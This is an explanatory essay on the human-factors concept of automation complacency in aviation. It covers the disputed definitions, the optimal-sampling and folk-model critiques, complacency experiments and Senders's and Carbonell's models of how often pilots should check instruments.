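# When Is Too Little Monitoring "Complacency"? The Optimal-Sampling and Folk-Model Critiques of a Human-Factors Concept

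## What automation complacency means and why the term is disputed

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers and accident investigators usually infer complacency from a failure that the operator missed. Most of the writing about it comes from aviation, where autopilots, flight computers and warning systems now do much of what pilots once did by hand. Researchers disagree about how to define it, and some doubt that it explains anything.

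On a clear night in December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when a light that should have confirmed the landing gear was safe did not come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet under autopilot while the captain and first officer removed the bulb fitting to check it and then struggled to reassemble it. The autopilot disengaged, and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, and a radar operator who had seen the descent asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew never noticed that they had left their altitude, and they flew into the ground. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper on the promises and problems of automated cockpits, listed the accident under "failure to monitor".

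To fairly call the crew complacent, one would need to know how often a crew with a landing-gear problem should check the altimeter, and whether this crew checked it less often. In Miami the shortfall was probably so large that it would fail any sensible standard. Even so, "complacent" implies self-satisfaction, and two pilots struggling with a lamp are better described as preoccupied. Gawron's (2019) review of complacency research, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, gives the accident as an example of distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley found that such distraction was the most frequent reason for failing to monitor in the aviation incidents they analysed, and they counted over-reliance on automation separately.

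### What a monitor does

Pilots and operators of many other large systems work under supervisory control, in which a machine does the moment-to-moment controlling while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Monitoring is the watching part, and it includes working out what the readings mean together. In Wiener and Curry's example, an aircraft is 100 miles from its destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour. The remaining half hour of flight will take 50 gallons, but the tanks hold 40. A pilot who read every figure without doing the calculation would miss the problem.

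Nobody can monitor every system at once. Wiener and Curry reported 188 warnings and caution alerts on a Boeing 707 and 455 on a 747, and they observed that pilots tend to deal with one thing at a time, especially when a task is unusual. They considered monitoring necessary but generally lower in priority than "event-driven tasks", which crews perform in response to an occurrence such as a dark landing-gear light.

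So the operator samples, which means checking a source of information from time to time instead of continuously. The sampling rate is the number of checks per unit of time. Suppose a pilot checks the altitude every 30 seconds, and a certain fault leaves 20 seconds between its first visible sign and the point where recovery is no longer possible. If the fault is equally likely to begin at any moment, a pilot who keeps perfectly to this schedule will still miss it one time in three, because it will begin and become unrecoverable between two checks.

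Judging whether the schedule was good requires a normative model, which calculates how often an operator should sample, given stated goals, costs and failure rates. An operator who samples less often than that is undersampling.

Evidence on human attention suggests that even careful operators struggle to monitor automation continuously. UCSB (the University of California, Santa Barbara) reported on a study in which pilots missed a surprising number of altitude callouts and frequently admitted that their minds had wandered. Casner, one of the researchers, described watching over a computer system while it works as "incredibly trying, if not impossible, for a human being to do well". Operators who rarely find faults also get little practice at finding them. Wiener (1985), in *Cockpit Automation*, suspected that good equipment made monitoring worse, since a device could be so dependable that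 a pilot's ability to monitor it effectively became questionable.

### Definitions, and the standard they leave out

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. It collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and anyone else who has seen something that seemed to threaten flight safety, and it received 1,464 of them in its first three months, according to Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*. Its analysts needed categories. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, traces the standard definition of complacency to their coding manual, which describes a "self-satisfaction" that can lead people to stop watching closely because of an "unjustified assumption" that the system is in order. (Later papers tend to cite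 the quarterly report itself for this definition, but the word "complacency" does not occur in it.)

To apply the ASRS definition, one must decide whether a pilot's assumption that a system is working is "unjustified", but the definition does not specify how much checking such an assumption requires. If a device fails on one flight in a thousand, a pilot who assumes it is working will be right 999 times, and the one failure does not by itself make the assumption unjustified.

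In the title of a 1981 paper for a Flight Safety Foundation seminar, Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, asked whether the term was useful for air safety. He defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion", which raises the same difficulty, since suspicion can only be low relative to the level a situation calls for. According to Prinzel, Wiener proposed that researchers begin studying complacency to develop effective countermeasures, because the term came up so often in ASRS reports and accident analyses. Two decades later, Prinzel still found little consensus on what complacency is or how best to measure it, though researchers agreed that it was a serious problem.

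Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, offered a working definition with three parts: a human operator monitors an automated system, the monitoring falls below some standard or optimal value, and the system's performance observably suffers as a result. This improves on "self-satisfaction" because it concerns what operators do rather than how they feel. But the charge of complacency rests on the second part, and the definition does not specify the standard.

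Sometimes a rule provides a standard for judging a crew. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines DC-9-82 crashed just after take-off from Detroit because the crew had not extended the flaps and slats on its wings, and the warning system that should have alerted them was not working. According to Prinzel, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist. A checklist is a clear standard because a crew either runs it or does not. It is much harder to find a rule for how often a pilot should look at the altimeter while the autopilot is flying and a warning light needs attention.

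Without a rule or a calculation, people tend to infer the second part of the definition from the third, concluding that the monitoring was inadequate because the operator missed the failure. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define automation-induced complacency solely by the missed failure, as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". By that definition, a pilot who looks every five seconds but happens to miss a malfunction is complacent, while a pilot who never looks is not, as long as nothing fails during the flight.

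### A state of mind, a pattern of behaviour, a verdict

The term is disputed partly because people use it for different things. ASRS and Wiener define complacency as a state of mind. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) used the word in this sense when it wrote that the comfort and relative quiet of a jet cockpit favour complacency more than the noisy cockpits of earlier years did. A state of mind is hard for observers to establish, and apparently for the person in it too. An ASRS bulletin quotes the remark that complacency is harder to recognise than fatigue because everything seems to be progressing smoothly.

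Psychologists have tried to measure the mental side of complacency with questionnaires. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman built a 20-item scale of "complacency potential", which treats complacency as a lasting disposition that is stronger in some people than in others. One item is about whether people save time by using cash machines instead of bank tellers. Prinzel and colleagues later gave the scale to 40 undergraduates who had to monitor an automated system while doing two manual tasks. Gawron reports that the students with high complacency scores monitored worse, which supports the scale. But the same students also did worse at the manual tracking task, and scores on the scale correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as failing to notice signposts. The scale may well measure general inattentiveness as much as any attitude to automation. *Automation-induced complacency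 potential* (2019) introduced a newer scale with one set of items about relieving workload and another about monitoring. The workload items correlated moderately with the older scale, but the monitoring items did not.

Other writers use the word for a pattern of behaviour. Flight Safety Foundation (2010) defined automation complacency as an operator "no longer applying the appropriate automation supervision and monitoring", and the 2019 scale paper describes it as "sub-optimal monitoring". In principle, an observer can test for this behaviour by counting how often the operator looks, without knowing the operator's mood. An anxious or overworked operator can undersample just as a contented one can. But the words "appropriate" and "sub-optimal" still presuppose a standard.

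The behaviour called complacency can also be something vaguer. Wiener and Curry printed a letter from a flight training manager who complained of "inactivity or complacency" in good first officers. The pilots showed it when they returned to the older Boeing 707 for command training after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, and the airline doubled their en-route training time. The manager described no automation failure, and nobody had missed anything in Parasuraman and Manzey's sense. The complaint seems to have been that the pilots had become passive.

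"Complacency" can also be a judgment of a person, which is the sense closest to ordinary speech. The consultant Gemma Innes-Jones observed in 2012, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces, that everyday usage often suggests "wilful and ill-advised neglect". Air safety investigators were familiar with this tone long before then. The International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) list a paper called "Complacency - It Kills". The reproach also appears in research writing. Prinzel reported that the NTSB blamed an unused checklist for the Detroit crash, then said that the crew's "complacent reliance" on automation was partly the cause. The word "complacent" adds a claim about why the crew did not use the checklist, which the omission alone cannot support.

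Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people supervise automated systems, objected to this use in 2000. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor systems design. One of Parasuraman and Manzey's own conclusions partly supports this objection. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. This suggests that complacency is more an effect of the work than a defect of character.

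An investigator can move from one use of the term to another without noticing, inferring too little monitoring from a missed failure, then a relaxed attitude from too little monitoring, and then treating that attitude as a personal fault. Each step needs its own evidence. Some researchers have been wary of this from the start. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who reported what they called the first empirical evidence of the performance consequences of automation-induced complacency, put the word "complacency" in quotation marks.

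### The two critiques

Moray and Inagaki's main argument is that a missed failure does not by itself show inadequate monitoring, since even an operator who samples at the best possible rate will miss some failures. They held that operators can be called complacent only if they sampled less often than a normative model prescribes.

Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who work on human error and the safety of complex systems, object to the word "complacency". They regard it as a folk label, an everyday term that assigns blame without explaining behaviour. Critics who share this view point out that the literature often defines it by substituting another label. For example, SKYbrary, an online aviation-safety reference, lists "overconfidence", "self-satisfaction" and "loss of situation awareness" among its supposed equivalents.

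The two objections would lead to different conclusions if someone measured an operator's monitoring. If eye-tracking records showed that a pilot had looked at the altimeter half as often as a sound normative model required, Moray and Inagaki could accept that the pilot was complacent. Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods would still ask why the pilot had looked so seldom, and they would not accept "complacency" as the answer.

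## Experiments that infer complacency from missed failures

Moray and Inagaki's objection concerned experiments in which a computer takes over a monitoring task but occasionally misses something, and a person has to catch what it misses. The researchers count how many of these automation failures the person detects. If the person detects few, the researchers conclude that the automation has made the person complacent.

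An early experiment of this kind found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The researchers worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning to give air traffic controllers more computer assistance. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a label showing its altitude and speed. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which required constantly comparing labels. Half of them worked unaided. The other half had a computer aid that announced most of these pairs, and the researchers told them that it would miss a few and that catching those was an important part of the job. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs that appeared, one in the first half hour and one near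 the end.

Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to rely more on the computer and fall further behind the unaided students as the session went on. But the aided students caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the computer missed (two pairs for each of 20 students), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40. The aided students were slower at the first failure, taking an average of 28 seconds compared with 14. By the second failure, the gap had shrunk to about two seconds and was not statistically significant.

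All the misses came at the second failure. Five of the 20 aided students overlooked that pair, but so did four of the 20 unaided students, who had no automation to be complacent about. The pairs became harder to find as people tired. Without the aid, average detection time rose from about 20 seconds in the first hour to 30 in the second. If the researchers had tested only the aided group, they could easily have attributed all five misses to complacency.

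The experiment also included a rough check on how much the students were scanning. Occasionally three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which was obvious to anyone who glanced at the label. Both groups spotted the Xs about equally fast, and neither slowed down significantly over the two hours. Thackray and Touchstone took this as a sign that scanning had stayed fairly constant. But they were cautious about generalizing, because their students seemed to take the role of backup seriously, two hours is a short time, and future air traffic systems would probably fail much less often than the simulated one.

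### Three tasks at once

A large effect appeared when people had other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported tests of 40 people on a personal-computer flight simulation. A report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), had described the main experiment a year earlier and gives much of the detail.

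Twenty-four adults did three tasks at the same time on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges for malfunctions. Each gauge's pointer moved constantly around the middle of the scale until a malfunction shifted its centre of movement away from the middle. Malfunctions occurred 16 times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments.

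The computer handled most of the gauge task. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. After that the fault disappeared by itself.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). (Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the lower figure as 52%, which does not match the original report.) For the others, reliability alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected monitoring to be worse when reliability was constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning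 that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

The results fitted the prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable-reliability group did better in every later block. Overall, that group detected 82% of the automation failures, against 33% for the constant-reliability group. The two groups had been about equally good at the gauge task when they did it by hand, and they responded about equally fast to the failures they caught. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the variable-reliability group.

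In the 1993 paper's second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures whether reliability was constant or variable. This helps explain why Thackray and Touchstone found so little evidence of complacency, since their students also had only one display to watch. It also makes it hard to attribute the failures missed by people with three tasks to boredom or blind faith in the computer, either of which should have affected people with one task at least as much.

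### Rarer failures, and trained pilots

Automation that missed two of 16 malfunctions would not stay in use for long in a real cockpit. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once per session. People who were also tracking and managing fuel were again much worse at detecting the failure than people who only had to watch the gauges. But each person had only one chance to detect a failure, so the result shows a difference between the two conditions but provides very little evidence about any individual who missed it.

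Most participants in these experiments were not pilots. Later work extended the finding to pilots, though expertise may reduce the effect. *The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) compared experts with novices on the same kind of simulation, again with the gauge task automated and the other two done by hand. The experts did better on the automated task at every level of reliability, and their performance on the manual tasks did not suffer. This comparison does not test whether the gap between constant and variable reliability would appear again.

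*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army experiment that used a similar simulation. The researchers gave 17 military aviators automation that was 70% or 90% reliable and recorded how much they used it. The paper treats complacency as another name for too much trust in a system, but the aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation. With only 17 people, the experiment could have missed a real connection, but it does not support inferring an operator's attitude from behaviour. Aviators also scored better when they used the automation more, so heavy reliance was often a sensible choice. The researchers did not count missed failures, so their experiment is not a replication of the 1993 result.

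### The step from a miss to complacency

The researchers in the 1990s measured whether people detected automation failures and how long they took. They did not record how often people looked at the gauges, as later researchers did by tracking eye movements, and they did not calculate how often people should have looked. To get from their measurements to complacency, one has to argue roughly as follows:

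1. The operator missed an automation failure.
2. An operator who was checking as often as they should would have caught it.
3. So the operator was checking less often than they should, which is what complacency means.

The experiments show that participants missed failures. Inferring complacency from this also requires assuming that anyone who misses a failure was checking too rarely. That is not always true, because some failures begin and end between two well-timed checks.

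The ten-second limit in the 1993 experiment allows a rough estimate of how often participants checked the gauges. Suppose a participant looked at regular intervals and always recognised a malfunction on sight. Looking every 30 seconds would catch a third of the failures, about what the constant-reliability group managed. Looking every 12 seconds would catch about 83%, close to the variable-reliability group. To catch every failure, a participant would have had to look at least every ten seconds, or 180 times in a half-hour session that, with the more reliable automation, contained six failures.

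These figures are only illustrative. The pointers moved constantly, so people may well have looked at a shifted pointer without recognising the fault, in which case they looked more often than the calculation suggests. Even a precise figure would not show whether looking every 30 seconds was too seldom. That depends on how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with a drifting target or a low fuel tank, and the 1992 report describes no scoring rule from which participants could have known this. According to the report, the researchers told participants at the start of the experiment that the gauges would be automated and that they should therefore focus on tracking and fuel. The researchers also said that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants still had to supervise it.

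Defenders of the experiments reasonably reply that the researchers inferred complacency from a difference between groups, not from one unlucky miss. The groups did the same tasks under the same instructions, and the difference was far too large and persistent to be luck. Chance misses would have affected both groups. Constant reliability therefore made people worse at catching failures, and any account of monitoring has to explain why.

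The comparison does not show which group, if either, was monitoring at the right rate. The constant-reliability group may have been undersampling. The variable-reliability group may have checked the gauges too often because it had seen the automation behave erratically. Both groups may also have been wrong. Treating the better group's detection rate as the standard assumes that more detection is always worth the extra monitoring, which is the point in dispute.

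One result in the 1992 report does suggest that some participants were sampling badly. In the constant-reliability group, the automation failed seven times every ten minutes for half the participants and twice for the rest. If two people checked equally often, each check was three and a half times as likely to reveal a failure for the one with the less reliable automation. One would expect people with that automation to check more often and so catch a larger share of its failures. They did not catch a larger share, which the researchers called somewhat surprising. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 24 people divided among four conditions, but it is hard to see how both halves of the group could have been checking at the best rate for their automation.

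The design of the task may explain this without reference to attitude. Participants had no way of learning about the failures they missed, since the green light stayed on and the fault soon vanished. A participant who caught a third of seven failures would have noticed about two in ten minutes, as many as a participant with the more reliable automation who caught every one. The two systems could therefore have looked equally reliable to the people using them. If participants assumed that all was well, they may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the little they saw.

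Some later writers filled the gap in the argument by defining complacency as poor monitoring. Singh and colleagues, who tested 120 people on a similar simulation after short or long training, count a missed malfunction as complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of how people perform with automation, uses the term for the decline in monitoring performance itself. This shorthand is harmless in the laboratory, but it becomes a problem when someone applies the result to a pilot and readers take the word in its ordinary sense. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) instead put failures of monitoring under "misuse" of automation, which they defined as overreliance, but that term also presupposes a standard for how much reliance is appropriate.

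### Attention to the other tasks

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the effect to an active reallocation of attention, not to contentment. On their account, people with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those that only they can perform. This explains why the effect disappeared when the gauges were the only task. It also matches a separate experiment in the 1992 report, where people tracked the target better once a computer had taken over one of their other tasks, apparently because they had more attention to give to tracking.

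If this explanation were right and the constant-reliability group had moved its attention to the tracking and fuel tasks, it should have done better on them than the variable-reliability group. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on either task, and they concluded at the time that the variable-reliability group had not caught more failures by neglecting its other work. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the constant-reliability group really was looking too seldom, because looking more often would apparently have done little harm to its performance on the other tasks.

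The evidence is not decisive. Fuel scores in the companion experiment varied so much between people that even an apparent improvement was not statistically significant, so a modest drop in performance could have gone unnoticed here as well. Monitoring may also have taken extra effort, which a tracking score does not measure. The 2026 comparison of experts and novices suggests that when the automation was highly reliable, the experts may have kept up their monitoring by working harder mentally. Pilots can sustain that effort for an experimental session, but it may not be sensible on a ten-hour flight.

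The reallocation account is close to the views of the experimenters' critics. If people watch the gauges less because they are busy with tasks the researchers told them to concentrate on, they have set priorities, and Moray and Inagaki would ask only whether those priorities were good given the costs and the failure rate. Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods would say that the shift in attention already explains the missed failures, so the word "complacency" is unnecessary.

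## How often a changing signal needs to be looked at

Judging whether the people in these experiments undersampled requires knowing how often they should have looked. An early method of calculating this came from communications engineering and uses only how fast a gauge's reading can change.

Engineers treat a fluctuating reading as a sum of smooth waves, some slow and some fast. The frequency of the fastest wave is the signal's bandwidth, W, measured in cycles per second. According to the sampling theorem, which carries the names of the engineers Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, readings taken at regular intervals at a rate of at least 2W are enough to reconstruct the whole signal, including what it did between readings. (Strictly, the rate has to be slightly higher than 2W, because readings at exactly twice a wave's frequency could all fall where the wave crosses its midpoint.)

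Suppose a pointer swings up and back once every ten seconds (0.1 cycles per second). Someone who looks every ten seconds always finds it in the same place and may think it is stuck. Someone who looks every nine seconds finds it slightly earlier in its swing each time, so it seems to take 90 seconds to complete a full swing. To avoid such mistakes, the observer has to look more often than once every five seconds.

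The theorem assumes that the signal contains no frequencies above W, which a sudden jump always does. In this form, it also assumes that the observer takes exact readings at regular intervals and wants to know the signal's whole course. Reconstructing the signal's value at one moment uses readings from after that moment as well as before it, so an observer can sample as often as the theorem requires and still learn about an event too late to act on it.

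### Adding up the looks

An observer with several gauges has to fit all the looks into the available time. Suppose each look takes 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes.

| Bandwidth (cycles per second) | Looks needed per second | Share of the observer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 24% |
| **Total for three gauges** | **0.9** | **36%** |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% |
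| 0.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
| **Total for five gauges** | **2.7** | **108%** |

Monitoring the first three gauges leaves the observer almost two thirds of the time for other work. Monitoring all five requires more looks than the observer can make, since looks of 0.4 seconds each allow at most 2.5 a second. The observer must then look at some gauges less often than the theorem requires, take shorter looks, or ignore a gauge altogether. The theorem does not determine which gauge to neglect. If the observer missed something on this panel, it would be because of the panel's design, however diligent the observer was.

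In a report for NASA, *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) proposed using this kind of sum to design instrument panels. A designer would add another instrument only if the total still fitted. In their model, the duration of a look varies with the signal and the precision required. It equals K log₂(A/E) + C, where A is the typical size of the signal's swings, E is the error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed to take in one bit of information and C is a fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. Doubling the required precision therefore adds K to the duration of a look.

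The fixed time C also makes 2W the best rate in their model, not just a sufficient one. An observer who looks more often learns less from each look, because the reading has changed less since the last one, but moving the eyes still takes just as long.

An observer can miss events even when the total is below 100%. Senders and colleagues assumed that people attend to one source at a time, so when two gauges need attention at once, one has to wait, and an event on it may begin and end before the observer looks. They suggested treating this as a queueing problem, like customers waiting at a single counter, and calculating how often such clashes would lead to a missed signal.

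### Senders's experiments

John Senders tested whether people really look at gauges at the rate the theorem prescribes. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes his experiments. In the one he published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four gauges and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set limit. The pointers moved unpredictably, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 cycles per second. The students did this for an hour a day for 30 days while a camera filmed their eyes, and Senders analysed three minutes of film from each hour.

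The students looked more often at the faster gauges. They made about 0.05 + 2.44W looks per second, close to the theorem's 2W, and the correlation was 0.98. Fitts, Jones and Milton had earlier studied the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and argued that pilots look most often at the most important instruments. Moray later pointed out that those instruments might instead have had the fastest pointers. Nobody could check, because Fitts and his colleagues had not recorded what the instruments showed.

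Senders's 1983 doctoral thesis reported four more experiments he had run in the 1960s. Five high school students, each with at least ten hours of training, watched six gauges with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 cycles per second. The number of looks per second again rose almost linearly with bandwidth (W), but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. On that line, the students looked at the slowest gauge about 0.20 times a second, more than three times the theorem's rate of 0.06, and at the fastest about 0.47 times a second, half the theorem's rate of 0.96.

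Senders suggested that people forget what a slow gauge showed and look again to refresh their memory, which leaves less time for the fast ones. He also considered whether people could see a pointer's speed as well as its position. An extended version of the theorem shows that an observer who reads both needs only W looks a second instead of 2W. But the slope of 0.61 was lower than even this version predicts, and Eisma and colleagues point out that the extended theorem cannot explain why the results for four and six gauges differed so much.

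### Replications with modern eye tracking

Researchers often cited Senders's work but rarely repeated it, and his results came from groups of only five people. Eisma and colleagues showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six gauges with the same bandwidths as in Senders's later experiments. The students pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed its limit. An eye tracker recorded their gaze 2,000 times a second, compared with 12 frames a second for Senders's film. The line relating how often students looked at a gauge to its bandwidth was almost the same as Senders's, with a slope of about 0.6 and an intercept of about 0.2 looks a second.

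The shortfall on the fast gauges may be partly due to how looks were counted. The researchers counted consecutive looks at the same gauge as one, and Senders and colleagues had already shown in 1966 how this lowers the figures for fast gauges. If the observer chooses which gauge to look at next at random, in proportion to the theorem's rates, 40% of the looks on this panel go to the fastest gauge. So 40% of the looks at that gauge immediately follow another look at it and are not counted separately. This reduces the expected count from 0.96 a second to about 0.58, much closer to what the researchers observed. The correction hardly changes the figure for the slowest gauge, so it cannot explain why people looked at that gauge so often.

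Eisma and colleagues also recorded the position of every pointer while they tracked the students' eyes, which Senders had been unable to do. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a gauge when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at pointers that were moving fast. The position of the gauges on the panel, which is not part of the theorem, mattered too. The slope was 1.00 in the layout that required the least eye movement, where the two fastest gauges were in the middle, and 0.44 in the layout that required the most.

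Senders thought his theory applied only to people who had learned how each signal behaved ("No novices need apply"). But the students in the replication practised for only 20 seconds on a single gauge and still produced nearly the same line. Eisma and colleagues concluded that people did not need learned bandwidths, because they could see fast pointers in their peripheral vision.

Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this by blocking peripheral vision. Thirty-three students watched one-minute versions of the same videos twice, once in full view and once through a window that followed their gaze and was slightly larger than one gauge. The average slope was 0.47 in full view and 0.095 with the window, so with the window the students looked at fast and slow gauges almost equally often. They detected 47% of the limit crossings in full view and 31% with the window.

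The experiment shows that much of the relationship between bandwidth and looking can arise without learning, though experienced operators may still learn bandwidths. Each student spent only seven minutes with the window, and the gauges changed places between videos, so learning one layout helped little with the next. Even so, the students gave the faster gauges a larger share of their attention by the end of each minute than at the start. The researchers suggested repeating the experiment with a fixed layout and hours of practice.

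### Watching for a limit

In all these experiments, people had to notice when a pointer crossed a limit, but they did not need to know its whole course, which is what the theorem is about. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this difference in 1966. They called watching for a limit "check-reading" and thought that most real observers do this most of the time.

They also explained why the 1964 results fitted the theory anyway. All four pointers swung equally far and had limits at the same distance, so the signals differed only in speed. If one gauge moves like another but three times as fast, almost any sensible schedule will include three times as many looks at it. Senders and colleagues wrote that looking would not have been proportional to bandwidth if the limits had been at different distances. The straight line is therefore good evidence that people divided their attention sensibly, but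 weak evidence that they were reconstructing signals. The prediction specific to the theorem is a slope of 2, and the experiments gave 2.44 and 0.61.

For someone watching for a limit, the best time for the next look depends on what the last one showed. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, call this the conditional sampling model, in contrast to the periodic model, which has a fixed rate for each gauge. (Senders's thesis also contains a model in which people choose gauges at random with fixed probabilities.) The 1966 report derived a rule for the longest safe wait. If the signal has an average of zero and the last reading was Y, the observer should look again when

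ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

Here L is the limit, σ is the standard deviation of the signal and ρ, which falls as time passes, is the correlation between the last reading and the present value. The first term is the best guess at the present value. The second is a margin for uncertainty, and n sets its size according to the risk the observer will accept. The rule treats the signal as normally distributed.

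Suppose a gauge's limit is two standard deviations above its average, and an observer accepts a 1% chance that the pointer will be over the limit at the next look, which makes n about 2.33. Suppose also that the correlation between readings falls exponentially with time, to 37% after ten seconds. If the pointer was at its average at the last look, the observer can wait 6.7 seconds. If it was halfway to the limit, the observer can wait only 1.3 seconds. If the limit is instead 2.33 standard deviations above the average, an observer who has just seen the pointer at its average never needs to look again, because the risk never exceeds 1%. The theorem would give the same sampling rate in every case.

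The theorem can also prescribe less looking than a limit-watcher needs. In the 2018 replication, the students looked at the slowest gauge about once every five seconds, although the theorem required only one look every 17. They still caught only 31% of its limit crossings, compared with at least 47% on every other gauge. A press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing, so someone who looked a few seconds later might be able to work out that the pointer had crossed, but would be too late to respond.

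These experiments also provide little evidence about rare events. The students saw between 74 and 115 crossings in each 90-second video, or roughly one a second. A pilot may go for months without seeing an automated system fail.

### When automation keeps the signal steady

Moray later drew on sampling theory in his argument about complacency, but the theorem alone cannot determine how closely to watch an automated system, because the only property of the gauge it uses is bandwidth. In the 1990s experiments on complacency, people watched the same kind of moving pointers whether the automation failed often or rarely. If the pointers had the same bandwidth, the theorem would give the same number of looks in both cases.

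Automation also changes the signal. While an autopilot holds an aircraft level, as it did at first in the Miami accident, the altimeter barely moves and its bandwidth is close to zero. By the theorem, the pilot hardly needs to look at it. Once the autopilot disengages, the altitude can change much faster, and the earlier bandwidth no longer applies. A pilot could prepare for this by looking as often as an uncontrolled aircraft would require, but that would mean watching the altimeter as if there were no autopilot. To choose a rate between these extremes, the pilot needs to know how likely the autopilot is to fail, how quickly a failure would become dangerous and what else needs attention. Later models include some of these factors by assigning penalties to looking and to missing an event.

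The students' reliance on peripheral vision could also cause them to miss slow changes. A fast pointer can draw the eye by itself, but a steady altimeter that begins to drift slowly may not. To address this, Eisma and colleagues proposed making an indicator more conspicuous when the situation is dangerous but its pointer is hardly moving.

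## How often to check when looking has a cost

A fuel gauge moves so slowly that, by the sampling theorem, a pilot hardly needs to look at it, but an unexpected loss of fuel can be fatal. The roll indicator moves much faster, although a deviation in roll often matters less. Carbonell (1966), in *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling*, added these differences in severity to the theory. Like Senders, he treated the instruments as a queue, and he proposed that the pilot next looks at the one that is riskiest to leave unchecked.

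Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, set out the rule in full. Each instrument has a threshold beyond which its reading could lead to disaster. Cᵢ is the cost of instrument i passing its threshold, and Pᵢ is the probability that it has passed it since the last look. Every 0.4 seconds, the pilot looks at the instrument with the highest value of

Cᵢ × Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)

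Suppose the altimeter has a cost of 10 and a 2% chance of being past its threshold, while the airspeed indicator has a cost of 3 and a 10% chance. The altimeter scores 0.20 and the airspeed indicator 0.33, so the pilot looks at the airspeed indicator first. Dividing by 1 − Pᵢ ensures that the pilot eventually looks at low-cost instruments too. An instrument with a cost of 1 scores 9 when its probability reaches 90%, and 99 at 99%.

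The probability that a reading has passed its limit grows while the pilot looks elsewhere. The limit-watching rule of 1966 assumes that a signal tends to return to its average by itself. Carbonell thought this was wrong for a high-performance aircraft, which stays off its altitude until someone corrects it. His model therefore uses the last reading seen as the best guess at an uncorrected reading, with uncertainty that grows over time. He also added a term for forgetting and for slow, sustained drift, which pushes the probability towards certainty if nobody looks for long enough. As a result, his model never allows an observer to ignore a gauge for ever, as the earlier rule could.

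### Testing the model on pilots

Three military pilots flew a Link trainer, a flight simulator, while electrodes recorded their eye movements. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire on how much deviation they would accept on each instrument and how serious a larger one would be. They also drew curves showing how their concern would grow, from none to "total panic", if an instrument stopped working. The researchers combined the answers with the recorded signals and simulated seven 96-second stretches of flight.

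The results for two of the pilots, James Fisher and Dante Memmolo, during a full-circle turn were as follows.

| Share of looks | Fisher, observed | Fisher, model | Memmolo, observed | Memmolo, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 22.7% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Airspeed | 12.1% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Altimeter | 14.4% | 15.8% | 25.4% | 20.4% |
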